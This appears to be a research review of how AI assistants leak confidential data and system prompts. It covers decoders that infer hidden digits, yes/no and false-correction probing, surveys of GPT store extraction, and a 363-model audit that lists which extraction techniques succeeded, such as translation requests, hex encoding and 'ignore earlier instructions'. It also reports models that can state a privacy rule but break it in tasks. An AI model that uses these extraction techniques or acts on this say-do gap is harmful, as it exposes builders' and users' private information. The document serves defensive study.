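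The lists of numbers matter, since creative and conversational requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But a secret can also affect the rest of a model's text. In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues used a single-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots, then removed every digit from the replies. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus 4.6's secret 61.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When they retrained the decoders on shuffled labels, none did significantly better than chance.

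At August 2026 prices, the queries to Opus 4.6 needed to train the decoder cost 134 dollars for two-digit secrets and 4,994 dollars for the four-digit method. It would not be worth spending that to get into Larkfield's leave database alone, but the same decoder could be used on every assistant that runs on Opus 4.6.

### What accuracy per digit says about the whole number

Guessing gets one digit in ten right, an accuracy of 0.1. If the decoder's errors on different digits are independent, this accuracy also gives its chance of getting a whole number right:

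chance of the whole number = (accuracy per digit)^(number of digits)

The decoder's best accuracy per digit on eight-digit secrets was 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this formula, it would get the whole number right about once in 1,250 tries (0.41^8 = 0.0008), which is far better than the one in 100 million expected from guessing but of little use against a system that locks after five wrong entries.

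Errors evidently clustered in the same secrets, which makes sense for a method that uses each recovered digit to ask for the next. On four-digit secrets from Opus 4.6, the best accuracy per digit was 0.89. If errors were independent, 63 per cent of whole numbers would be correct, but the researchers got 82 per cent. The early digits were much easier to recover than the later ones. For eight-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best method always got the first digit right, which cuts the possibilities from 100 million to 10 million.

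### How the wording of the instruction marks the secret

A builder worried about a secret will probably write a firmer instruction. Fairoze and colleagues tested five wordings with two-digit secrets, from a long formal policy to a single line asking the model to keep the secret private. They also tested a memory file with a note that everything in it was confidential. The table shows accuracy per digit, with the firmest wording on the left.

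| Model | Formal policy | Strict rule, secret last | Standard wording | One line | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.256 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.683 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.142 | 0.231 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.420 | 0.170 | 0.083 |
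| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

With the formal policy, the decoder's accuracy on Opus 4.6 was 0.643 per digit. If its errors were independent, it would recover about 41 per cent of two-digit secrets in full, against 1 per cent by guessing. With the single line, the decoder did worse than guessing. Reversing its guesses could help an attacker with the stories, but it doesn't help here because ruling out one digit still leaves nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its secret almost completely under every wording.

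Fairoze and colleagues attribute this to suppression. They argue that a firmer instruction makes a model avoid the protected value more consistently, which makes the gap easier to notice. In a test that supports this, the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, and the decoder recovered only the one the model was told to protect.

The casual wordings may be less safe than the low scores suggest. The decoder was trained only on the standard wording, so a score of 0.054 shows that this decoder failed, but one trained on the single line might do better. The test also used only ten secrets that the decoder had not seen, so small differences between columns mean little.

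Larkfield's confidentiality instruction covers the whole prompt without naming the password. Fairoze and colleagues think this would leave a decoder with little information about the password. They have not tested passwords made of letters and words. If Larkfield replaced the general instruction with a strict rule about a particular PIN, that PIN might become easier to recover.

A user can also tell the model to hide the secret in its reply using a code she chooses. Fairoze and colleagues had assistants represent each digit of a social security number by a count of exclamation marks. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus also wrote the number openly in 69 trials, which an exact search would catch, but Gemini never wrote it openly.

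### Getting one fact with a yes or a no

Often the attacker doesn't need a decoder, because a harmless-looking question can have an answer that depends on the secret. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested this on Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and on five other families of open models. Each system prompt described a service, such as a hospital portal or a company's personnel assistant, and contained invented records for three people and a rule that the logged-in user could see only her own. The requests came in six languages, and none used special tricks.

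One set of questions asked for only a yes or no, such as whether a named person had a certain diagnosis or was born before the user. Another gave a false detail, such as a wrong social security number, and asked the model to correct it.

| Model | Direct requests that revealed the record | False statements that revealed it | Diagnosis answers that were right | Age answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
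| Apertus 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% | 71% |
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 93% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 55% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 45% | 96% |

The last two columns count only questions that the model answered, and guessing would be right about half the time. Gemma 4 31B was never tricked by a false statement, and its answers about diagnoses were uninformative because it nearly always said no. But when it answered the age question, it was right 96 per cent of the time, and a filter that looks for names and numbers would not catch an answer such as "yes".

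A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal much more than any single answer. Suppose Larkfield's prompt contained the finance director's salary, and an employee knew that it fell within a range 256,000 wide. She could ask whether it was above the midpoint, then repeat the question for the half that remained. Eight correct answers would narrow the range to 1,000. If the adviser were right only 71 per cent of the time, one wrong answer could send her to the wrong half, so she would have to check each step with differently worded questions.

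The false statements work differently because they lead the model to print the real value. The model apparently treats the request as a task of checking an entry. In 90 per cent of the leaking replies from Apertus, it marked the given value as wrong and supplied the right one. The wrong numbers were random, so only the correction revealed the real one. Adding a rule against confirming or correcting other people's details reduced disclosure only from 96 to 93 per cent on the smaller Apertus model and from 95 to 88 per cent on the larger.

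### Calculated answers and revealing refusals

A user can also ask for a value that the model has to calculate, such as the difference between her age and someone else's. A correct answer might be a lucky guess, so Otroshi Shahreza asked each question twice, the second time about a copy of the record with one field changed so that the correct answer was different. A model that made the same guess both times would get at least one wrong.

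Models with a thinking mode write out their reasoning before they answer. Turning this mode on raised the share of pairs in which Apertus 8B got both twins right from 26 to 91 per cent. For Qwen3 32B, the share rose from 25 to 69 per cent, while the share of direct requests that revealed the underlying field fell from 13 to 1 per cent. A tester who tried only direct requests would have concluded that thinking made Qwen more private. Gemma 4 almost stopped answering such questions when thinking was on.

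A refusal can also reveal information. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75 per cent of the people who had one and 25 per cent of those who didn't, most of whom got a "no". The model looked up the diagnosis first and then decided whether the answer was sensitive. If one person in ten had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that the person asked about had one from 10 to 25 per cent. A refusal would reveal nothing about the diagnosis if the model refused for everyone, as Gemma 4 31B did.

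### Records in the reasoning

A model can withhold protected details from its final answer but reveal them in its reasoning. This happened in 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, depending on the model. Olmo 3.1 32B Think almost never disclosed a record in its answers, but half of its replies disclosed one when the reasoning was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning did not significantly reduce disclosure in any of them.

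A secret in the model's reasoning only harms someone if another person can read that reasoning. Some products display it, logs may contain it, and some systems feed it back to the model in the next turn. Otroshi Shahreza tested the last case by removing the protected record after the first turn, leaving it only in the earlier reasoning, and then asking the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, and the larger Olmo model did so in none of 138.

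The percentages apply only to these prompts. All the records were invented, the largest model had 70 billion parameters, and nothing outside the model checked who was asking. A hospital that loaded only the logged-in patient's record would have no other records to expose.

### Rebuilding the function from finished work

A builder may lose the value of an assistant even if nobody learns a secret fact from it. In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions, reference data and small programs that equip a general model for specialised work. Some companies keep these packages on their own servers and charge customers for each finished task. The attacker in the study is a paying customer who submits ordinary tasks and sees only the results.

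Her software first proposes behaviours that the hidden skill might have, then designs tasks whose results would differ depending on which proposal is right. Next, it compares several plans for the whole package, writes the files, and revises them against the collected results. At each stage, it predicts what its own candidates would do on a task and sends the task only if those predictions differ.

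A rival could use the same method on Larkfield's adviser. Suppose its instructions say to refer anyone with more than 20 days of sick leave to the personnel department. The rival describes ten invented employees with between 5 and 50 days each, and sees the advice change between 20 and 25 days. A second batch shows that it changes between 20 and 21. She now has the rule, although the adviser only answered questions about sick leave.

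She still can't tell whether the prompt says "more than 20 days" or "at least 21 days". The two rules give the same advice for any whole number of days, so no question could distinguish them. More generally, Tsai and colleagues prove that if two skills produce the same results for every task, an attacker who considers them equally likely has at most an even chance of naming the right one. They therefore judge a copy of a skill by how well it performs the tasks.

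The researchers measured how much of the skill's benefit the copy retained. If a model completed 20 per cent of tasks without the skill and 70 per cent with it, a copy that reached 45 per cent would have recovered half the benefit. The study's headline figure of 86.8 per cent, from a median of 32 tasks per skill, is the top of a range that starts at 35.8 per cent, according to the introduction. The evaluation covered seven skills with only five test tasks, and the researchers had chosen skills known to improve performance, so other products may be harder to copy.

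The experiments assumed that the seller was already blocking requests for the skill and replies that reproduced its text. The attack still worked because it used neither. The seller's terms of service may forbid customers to build a competing product from the results, but the copy need not share any wording with the original. To prove a breach, the seller might have to rely on a behavioural comparison like the one Chen and colleagues tested, and a small change to the copy can sometimes make that comparison fail.

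## How common is disclosure in deployed assistants and current models?

Three research groups have tried to extract instructions from GPTs in OpenAI's store, and they report success rates between 80 and 97 per cent. A fourth group planted a code in the system prompts of hundreds of language models and extracted it from 82 per cent of them. The rates aren't directly comparable because the first three groups tested finished assistants with whatever protection their builders had added, while the fourth tested bare models that had been strictly instructed to keep the code secret.

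### Surveys of OpenAI's store

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by other builders, soon after OpenAI launched GPTs. They allowed up to three attempts on each, because a reply sometimes contained only the standard opening the platform gives every GPT, and asking again could produce the rest. They obtained the instructions of 210 of the 216, or 97.2 per cent. One of the other six replied only "Error". They also report a 100 per cent success rate for uploaded files, but only 24 of the GPTs had any, and 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate as low as 88 per cent.

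Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They drew a random 5 per cent sample from a list of 349,000 GPTs, of which 14,904 were still in the store. Their software sent each GPT a prepared request for its instructions, and they recorded whether it was vulnerable. The abstract reports that 92.20 per cent were, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues repeat that figure with the full sample size.

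The published counts cover far fewer GPTs. Ogundoyin and colleagues assessed only 200 GPTs from each of the two largest categories, "Other" and uncategorised, which together held about 10,000. The category results add up to 4,318 leaks among 4,648 GPTs, or 92.9 per cent, the same figure as in the paper's list of contributions. Weighting the categories by their size in the sample still gives about 93 per cent. But the 200 from each large category were the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random, so an estimate for the whole store depends heavily on 400 GPTs that are not a random sample.

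The obstacle was OpenAI's limit on messages. The conference version of the paper, *Unsafe by Design* (2025), reports that the researchers' two paid accounts could send a combined 100 messages every three hours. At that rate, sending one message to every GPT on the list would have taken about a year and a half.

Wu and colleagues tested the 12 top-ranked GPTs in each of eight store categories, 96 in all, running on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking. A plain request to repeat the instructions worked on 77 of them (80.2 per cent). The researchers then tried 12 variations of the request on the other 19. Well-known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or to play a character without rules, failed every time. Encoding the request as hexadecimal numbers worked on 12 of the 19, and filling the message with examples of an assistant complying worked on 16. In total, at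 least 93 of the 96 GPTs (97 per cent) disclosed their instructions.

| Survey | Sample | What counted as success | Attempts allowed | Original text to compare with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 216 GPTs | The reply contained the wanted information | Up to three | No | 97.2% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, May 2025 | 14,904 GPTs, with published results for 4,648 | Researchers marked the reply as a leak | One prepared request | No | 92.2% or 92.9% |
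| Wu and colleagues, December 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | The GPT output its prompt as asked | A basic request, then 12 variations on those that resisted | Only for rebuilt copies | 80.2%, or at least 96.9% with variations |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, November 2026 | 363 models, 346 of them testable | The exact planted code appeared | No fixed number | Yes | 81.5% of all, 85.5% of the testable |

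The store surveys found disclosure rates of 97, 93 and 80 per cent, in order of date. This decline may not reflect progress, because one extra technique was enough to close nearly all of the 17-point gap between the first and last. Yu and colleagues also ran a smaller test, which showed that the number of attempts matters a great deal. Four of them, all experienced in such attacks, tried to obtain the instructions of two GPTs that had a popular defensive prompt. With ten attempts each, they succeeded in five of the eight cases. Within the first three attempts, the limit used in their survey, they had succeeded in only one.

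The choice of GPTs probably matters too. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable, and their sample dates from the store's first three months, when many builders were trying the product out. Wu and colleagues tested only the most successful GPTs, whose builders have more to protect. They also cite Zhang and others' five-month study of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, which found nearly 90 per cent of prompts exposed. The lowest figure for popular GPTs comes from PRSA, a 2025 study. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, it found that 52 of 100 popular GPTs had their prompts exposed despite protections against leaks.

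None of the three store surveys could check its extractions against the builders' originals, so some of the successes may be made up. Wu and colleagues came closest by attacking their rebuilt copies and recovering what they had put in. This shows that their method can copy a prompt accurately, but not that their original extractions from other people's GPTs were accurate.

Confirmation from the owner is better evidence, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite two studies that obtained it. In 2023, researchers attacked 36 commercial applications with a method called HouYi and found 31 vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the faults. In the second study, PRSA, the researchers' copy of a popular mathematics GPT contained a hidden joke feature, and the developer confirmed that the original had it too.

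### An audit of 363 models

For their audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues started with the list of models on OpenRouter and removed duplicates and models without live chat. They fixed the remaining 363 as their targets on 6 October 2026. Earlier studies that used a protected secret in this way covered between two and ten models.

Every model received the same planted 16-character code and the same short system prompt, which told it never to reveal the code and explicitly prohibited several indirect methods, including translation, poetry and riddles. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which a researcher steered through a chat window. Software replaced the code with a placeholder in every reply before the agent saw it, so the agent could tell when it had succeeded but could not reveal the code in a later conversation.

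The campaign began with prepared techniques, which obtained the code from 234 models. The agent obtained it from two more using techniques from the research literature. The researcher then left the agent to work alone for about five and a half hours, and it obtained the code from another 59. After that, the researcher directed the agent through the difficult models that remained. The counts for this phase add up to 2,723 conversations with 68 models, which produced one more success.

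In total, 296 models disclosed the code, 50 did not, and 17 could not be tested, for instance because they produced only audio, had been withdrawn or required an age check. The models that disclosed it made up 82 per cent of the catalogue, or 86 per cent of those tested. The second figure is the better guide to how the models behaved, because it excludes models whose behaviour could not be observed. Four models released after the list was fixed also disclosed the code, and the researchers report them separately.

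### Which models kept the code

Half of the 50 models that held were OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google had five each, and xAI had two.

| Developer | Examples that disclosed the code | Examples that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
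| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview), Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max, Qwen3.8 27B | Two versions of Qwen3.8 Max |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | None |

Most of the newest flagship models from the large American companies did not disclose the code, though most of their predecessors from a few months earlier did. No tested OpenAI model numbered 5.5 or higher disclosed it, nor did the two latest versions of Grok or Meta's Muse Glimmer. Meta's Muse Spark models were among the 17 models that could not be tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which powered the attacking agent, disclosed the code when it was the target.

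Newer models weren't always safer, though. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it. A February version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus also kept it secret, but an April version didn't. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed the code, while their Pro versions did not. The Pro versions may be better at recognising an indirect request, although o1-pro disclosed the code. Chance may explain some of these differences, since a single conversation was enough to change how a model was classified.

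Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that kept the code secret has only withstood the techniques they tried. The last phase averaged 40 conversations per model, after earlier attempts had failed. By the usual calculation for null results, 40 failures in a row are compatible with a disclosure rate of up to 7 per cent for that mix of requests. An attacker with a better technique might succeed much more often.

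A model can also leak information about the code without revealing the code itself. MiMo-V2.6-Pro repeated a list of random three-character strings 20 times out of 20. When the researchers added the first three characters of the code to the list, it refused 8 times out of 20, and some of its replies mentioned that one item overlapped with protected information. In the same test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. The researchers already knew which fragment to add, but a stranger would have to find it among 238,328 possible combinations of letters and digits. Each later character would be much easier to find than the first three.

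### Why the counts cannot rank techniques

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues credited each success to the technique that first obtained the code from that model. Grouped by what the request asked for, the 296 successes look like this:

| What the request asked the model to do | Models credited |
|---|---|
| Translate, localise or paraphrase its instructions in another language | 166 |
| Rewrite or reformat its instructions in English | 73 |
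| Label the conversation as data and fill in a form | 21 |
| Reason inside a block that users supposedly could not see | 19 |
| Play both the attacker and the target | 8 |
| Repeat or supply its instructions for an audit | 4 |
| Save its instructions to a file | 3 |
| Answer a request buried in a very long text | 1 |
| Agree to small requests before the real one | 1 |

The first two groups account for four in five successes. Both present disclosure as an ordinary editing job in which the code is a detail to preserve. The system prompt had explicitly forbidden revealing the code through translation, but 116 models revealed it when the agent asked for their instructions in French.

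The audit can't show that translation is the best technique or French the best language, because the researchers removed each model from the queue once it had disclosed the code. Each technique was therefore tried only on the models where earlier ones had failed. The French translation request came first, so it was tried on the whole catalogue, including the easy targets. By the time the agent was working alone, at most 110 models were left.

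The number of successes credited to each technique depends on the order of testing at least as much as on the techniques. Suppose one technique works on 100 models and another works on the same 100 plus 20 more. If the tester uses the weaker technique first, that technique gets credit for 100 models and the stronger one for 20. In the opposite order, the stronger technique gets credit for 120 and the weaker one for none.

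A technique with a low count may still be strong. Paraphrasing in another language was the first technique to work on only 22 models in the catalogue, but these included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Localisation, in which the agent asked the model to adapt its instructions for a foreign market, was the first to work on 19, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. All four models had resisted the earlier requests, but the researchers did not repeat attempts systematically, so one of those requests might have worked on a second try.

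French has the same advantage as translation. It accounts for 119 successes. The other 32 languages account for 47 in the catalogue and four among the later models. A fair comparison would test every language on every model several times, in random order. With one technique, 33 languages, 346 models and five repetitions, that would take 57,090 conversations. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues set out to find how many models can be made to disclose a secret at all, and the funnel is a sensible way to do that.

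### From a bare model to a working assistant

If Larkfield's adviser ran on one of the 296 models, Larkfield would know that someone had once got that model to disclose a protected code. It would not know how often this happens, which matters a good deal to a company choosing between two models. A model that discloses the code in every conversation and one that does so once in a hundred both count as a single success. The second would have about a one in three chance of disclosing the code at least once in 40 conversations.

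The code was also a meaningless string, and a model might be less likely to disclose real data. Otroshi Shahreza's tests with invented personal records offer some evidence for this. Direct requests revealed no records from Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, although all three disclosed the random code in the audit. However, the audit used many tricks that those direct requests did not, so the techniques may explain the difference better than the content does.

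A working assistant can be easier or harder to attack than a bare model. The audited models had no files, tools or memory, all of which give an attacker other ways in. They also had no filter on their replies. A success required the exact code, so a program that searched each reply for those 16 characters would have blocked all 296 successes. A filter would help less in practice because attackers can disguise the text.

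The audit also counts models in a catalogue, so its percentages don't measure how common disclosure is among the assistants people use. It gives GPT-6 Astra the same weight as an old model tuned for storytelling, however many people use each, and it counts several versions of one model separately. The niche models may still matter. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter's traffic in which roleplay and storytelling made up over half of the use of open models.

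The store surveys are closer to Larkfield's situation, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model can keep a secret. GPT-5 never revealed the code during the audit, yet the GPTs that Wu and colleagues tested, which ran on GPT-4o or a version of GPT-5, revealed their instructions in response to a plain request four times out of five. The published figures don't separate the models, so GPT-4o may account for most of these disclosures. Another likely cause is that some builders never told their GPTs to keep anything secret. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI's own tool for drafting a GPT's instructions does not add protective wording, so the 80 per cent figure includes an unknown number of such GPTs.

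## Does a model that knows a confidentiality rule keep it?

Larkfield could test its adviser by asking whether it would reveal anything it shouldn't, rather than by attacking it. The answer is useful only if a model that knows a rule also follows it. To follow a rule, a model must be able to state it, recognise a case that falls under it, and act on it when such a case comes up in ordinary work.

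Suppose that Larkfield's tester, who can see the system prompt, asks the adviser for its rule about the hardship fund. It replies that it must not mention the fund unless an employee asks for it by name. She describes an employee who is in debt and has never heard of the fund, and asks whether the adviser may bring it up. It says no. The next day that employee writes that he is three months behind with his rent and asks what help he can get. The adviser lists a salary advance, a debt-advice line and the hardship fund. It broke the rule when answering the employee, even though it had stated the rule and applied it correctly when the tester asked.

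### The same scenario as a question and as a task

ConfAIde, a test that Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2023, checks whether models can reason about who should learn what. It uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a consulting specialist but not to dinner party guests. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *PrivacyLens* that ConfAIde relied mainly on questions. In its only practical task, which had 20 test cases, models turned meetings into summaries and lists of action items.

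Shao and colleagues presented every scenario to the models as both a question and a task. They collected 493 situations in which sharing something would break a privacy norm, using American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid participants. GPT-4 expanded each situation into a short story, then into a record of an AI agent using simulated email, calendars and notes. In one scenario, John asks his agent to write to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter.

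The researchers cut each record off just before the agent sent anything. They asked a model whether it would be acceptable to share the information with the recipient. Separately, they had the model write the final message, and a second model checked whether the message revealed the information. The second model agreed with the majority of human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

| Model | Questions right | Tasks that leaked | Questions right, with privacy reminder | Tasks that leaked, with privacy reminder |
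|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 99.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 100.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 98.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 91.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 71.8% | 20.5% |

Larger models gave better answers but were no better at keeping information confidential. Llama 3 70B got three times as many questions right as the 8B version and leaked more often. The smaller model sometimes avoided the task, for example by telling the recipient to look in the user's notes, but this doesn't explain its lower leak rate. Among replies that completed the task, the 8B model leaked in 23 per cent and the 70B model in 38 per cent.

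The privacy reminder, a general instruction added to the system prompt, also improved models' answers to the questions more than their behaviour. It raised GPT-3.5's score on the questions by 27 points and lowered its leak rate by 6. With the reminder, stronger models wrote more about privacy in their reasoning, but some then disclosed the information anyway.

The question scores overstate the models' ability to recognise improper disclosures, because the right answer was always "no". A model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent, even if it couldn't tell a proper disclosure from an improper one. The questions also named the information and the recipient, whereas in the task the model had to notice one sensitive lunch among the other calendar entries.

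### What a probe can read

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for the distinction inside four small open models. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, such as a doctor who discusses a patient's depression with a specialist or with friends at a party. They asked each model to judge the practice and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the point where it was about to answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether the practice was appropriate:

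P(appropriate) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, rescaled to be comparable, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ turns the result into a probability. At its best layer, the probe separated appropriate from inappropriate practices perfectly in all four models. On ConfAIde questions, which were not in its training data, it scored up to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

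The researchers next gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 role-plays. In one, the model plays Cameron, who knows in confidence that Alex has an eating disorder, and a colleague asks why Alex has been away so much. Sharing was inappropriate in half of the role-plays and appropriate in the rest. The model disclosed private information in 85 of the 200 (42.5 per cent).

It is unclear how many of those 85 disclosures were wrong. The paper counts the other 57.5 per cent as complying with the norm, which implies that all 85 were violations. If so, they all came from the 100 scenarios where the model should have kept quiet, and it failed in 85 per cent of them. But according to the instructions printed for the judging model, the information should stay private. If the researchers used those instructions for every scenario, some of the 85 may have been legitimate. The result on 270 confidentiality scenarios from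 ConfAIde is easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 24.1 per cent of them, and the other three models in 23.7 to 38.5 per cent.

A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can use the model's activations to tell the two kinds of practice apart, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. Wang, Xiong and Shu also probed the model while it was judging a practice, not while it was playing Cameron. The distinction may have been weaker or missing during the role-play, so the study does not show that the model represented a norm while breaking it.

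The researchers tested more directly whether the activations matter by pushing them along three directions, representing the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. Disclosure in the role-plays fell from 42.5 per cent to 5.0 per cent according to the paper's table, or 0.5 per cent according to its text. The directions evidently influence that model's behaviour, but pushing along them doesn't always reduce disclosure. On ConfAIde, the same change at full strength raised Llama 2's leak rate from 23.7 to 43.3 per cent.

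### Has the gap narrowed?

As of early 2025, models that knew a confidentiality rule did not reliably keep it. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the PrivacyLens comparison on GPT-4o with the privacy reminder. GPT-4o answered 98.0 per cent of the questions correctly but leaked in 33.1 per cent of the tasks, a higher rate than GPT-4's. In the same tasks, OpenAI's o1 leaked in 27.2 per cent, GPT-4.5 in 29.4 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 36.1 per cent.

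*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows signs of improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It contains 1,026 pairs of scenarios, each about a single photograph that is appropriate to share in one scenario and inappropriate in the other, so a model cannot score well by always refusing. The published scores imply that GPT-4o approved of sharing the image in about 10 per cent of the inappropriate cases when asked, but disclosed it in 90 per cent of them when carrying out the task. GPT-5 approved in about 16 per cent and disclosed the image in 57 per cent. The difference between answer and action therefore fell from about 80 percentage points to 41. GPT-5 still shared the image in 92 per cent of the appropriate cases, so it did not improve by refusing everything.

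Newer models vary widely in how often they leak private information. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list from an app that also held personal items. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report leak rates from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Agents protected credit-card details much better than personal preferences, which they leaked 85 per cent of the time.

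Both groups selected or reworded their tasks to tempt agents into oversharing. Their rates are too high to describe everyday use, and comparing them with the PrivacyLens figures would not show that models have become worse at keeping confidences. The results do show that recent models do not reliably keep them.

Reminders seem to work better than they did in 2024. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that a privacy-enhancing prompt reduced leaks in every frontier model tested, but the best of them, GPT-5.5, still leaked in 14.5 per cent of its responses.

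### Why models break rules they can state

One explanation is that the pressure to be helpful outweighs the rule. *Loose Lips* (2026) compared seven models in conversations between agents and found that models that completed more of the task also disclosed more. This is weak evidence that helpfulness conflicts with confidentiality, since a model that says little will both achieve little and disclose little. Goel and Gurevych's results show that an agent can be both useful and discreet. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Max included the necessary information about equally often, in 81 and 82 per cent of scenarios, but Claude leaked in 14 per cent and Qwen in 97 per cent.

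Another explanation is that the model doesn't notice it is disclosing anything. Wang, Yu and colleagues read the reasoning behind leaks and found that it rarely mentioned privacy, even with the reminder. They then had models list each piece of information they might share and who would receive it, and judge whether sharing it was acceptable, before writing the message. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent. Its average helpfulness fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3, so most of the leaks weren't necessary for the task.

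Of DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks, 18 happened because the model judged that the information was fine to share and three because it overlooked it. In another 11, the model correctly judged that it should withhold the information but disclosed it anyway. The last four involved unreliable scoring. In a separate run, the researchers told GPT-4o exactly which information was sensitive and ordered it not to share it. GPT-4o still did so in 21 of 493 tasks (4.3 per cent), and a failure to recognise sensitive information can't explain those leaks.

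The wording of the questions also accounts for part of the gap. Asking whether John's agent may tell his manager about the recruiter points out most of what the model would otherwise have to notice itself, and hints at the answer. A large gap remains even with Wang and Zhang's balanced pairs, which remove the advantage of always saying no. But their questions still direct the model to a particular flow of information, which an ordinary task does not.

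Most of these tests concern unstated social norms, whereas Larkfield's rules are written in the adviser's system prompt. Models also break explicit rules. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) labelled every item in a person's profile as appropriate or inappropriate to reveal, yet a questioner that adapted to the agent's replies obtained protected information in up to 75 per cent of conversations. Most of the models in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' audit broke an explicit rule too. An agent may also reveal a secret through its choices without ever stating it, as *AgentTell* (2026) found with browsing agents that had an explicit privacy instruction.

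### Asking before the event

The PrivacyLens figures suggest that an auditor who gets the correct answer from GPT-4 learns almost nothing about whether it will leak. Without the reminder, GPT-4 correctly objected to sharing in 481 of the 493 scenarios and leaked in 130. It answered wrongly in only 12 scenarios, so at least 118 of the leaks came in scenarios where it had answered correctly. The chance of a leak given a correct answer was therefore between 24.5 per cent (118/481) and 27.0 per cent (130/481), close to the overall rate of 26.4 per cent.

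A bad answer can also fail to predict a leak. Llama 3 8B failed to object in its answers to 338 of the 493 scenarios but leaked in only 105, so at least 233 of those 338 produced no leak.

Shao and colleagues asked whether sharing was acceptable, but an auditor may prefer to ask whether the assistant would share. The answer depends on details the question leaves out, such as how the employee words his request and which documents retrieval adds. The outcome can also vary between runs of the same task. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times instead of once, leak rates rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. If an agent leaks on some runs and not others, neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct prediction. A percentage could be, but the auditor would have to run the task repeatedly to check it.

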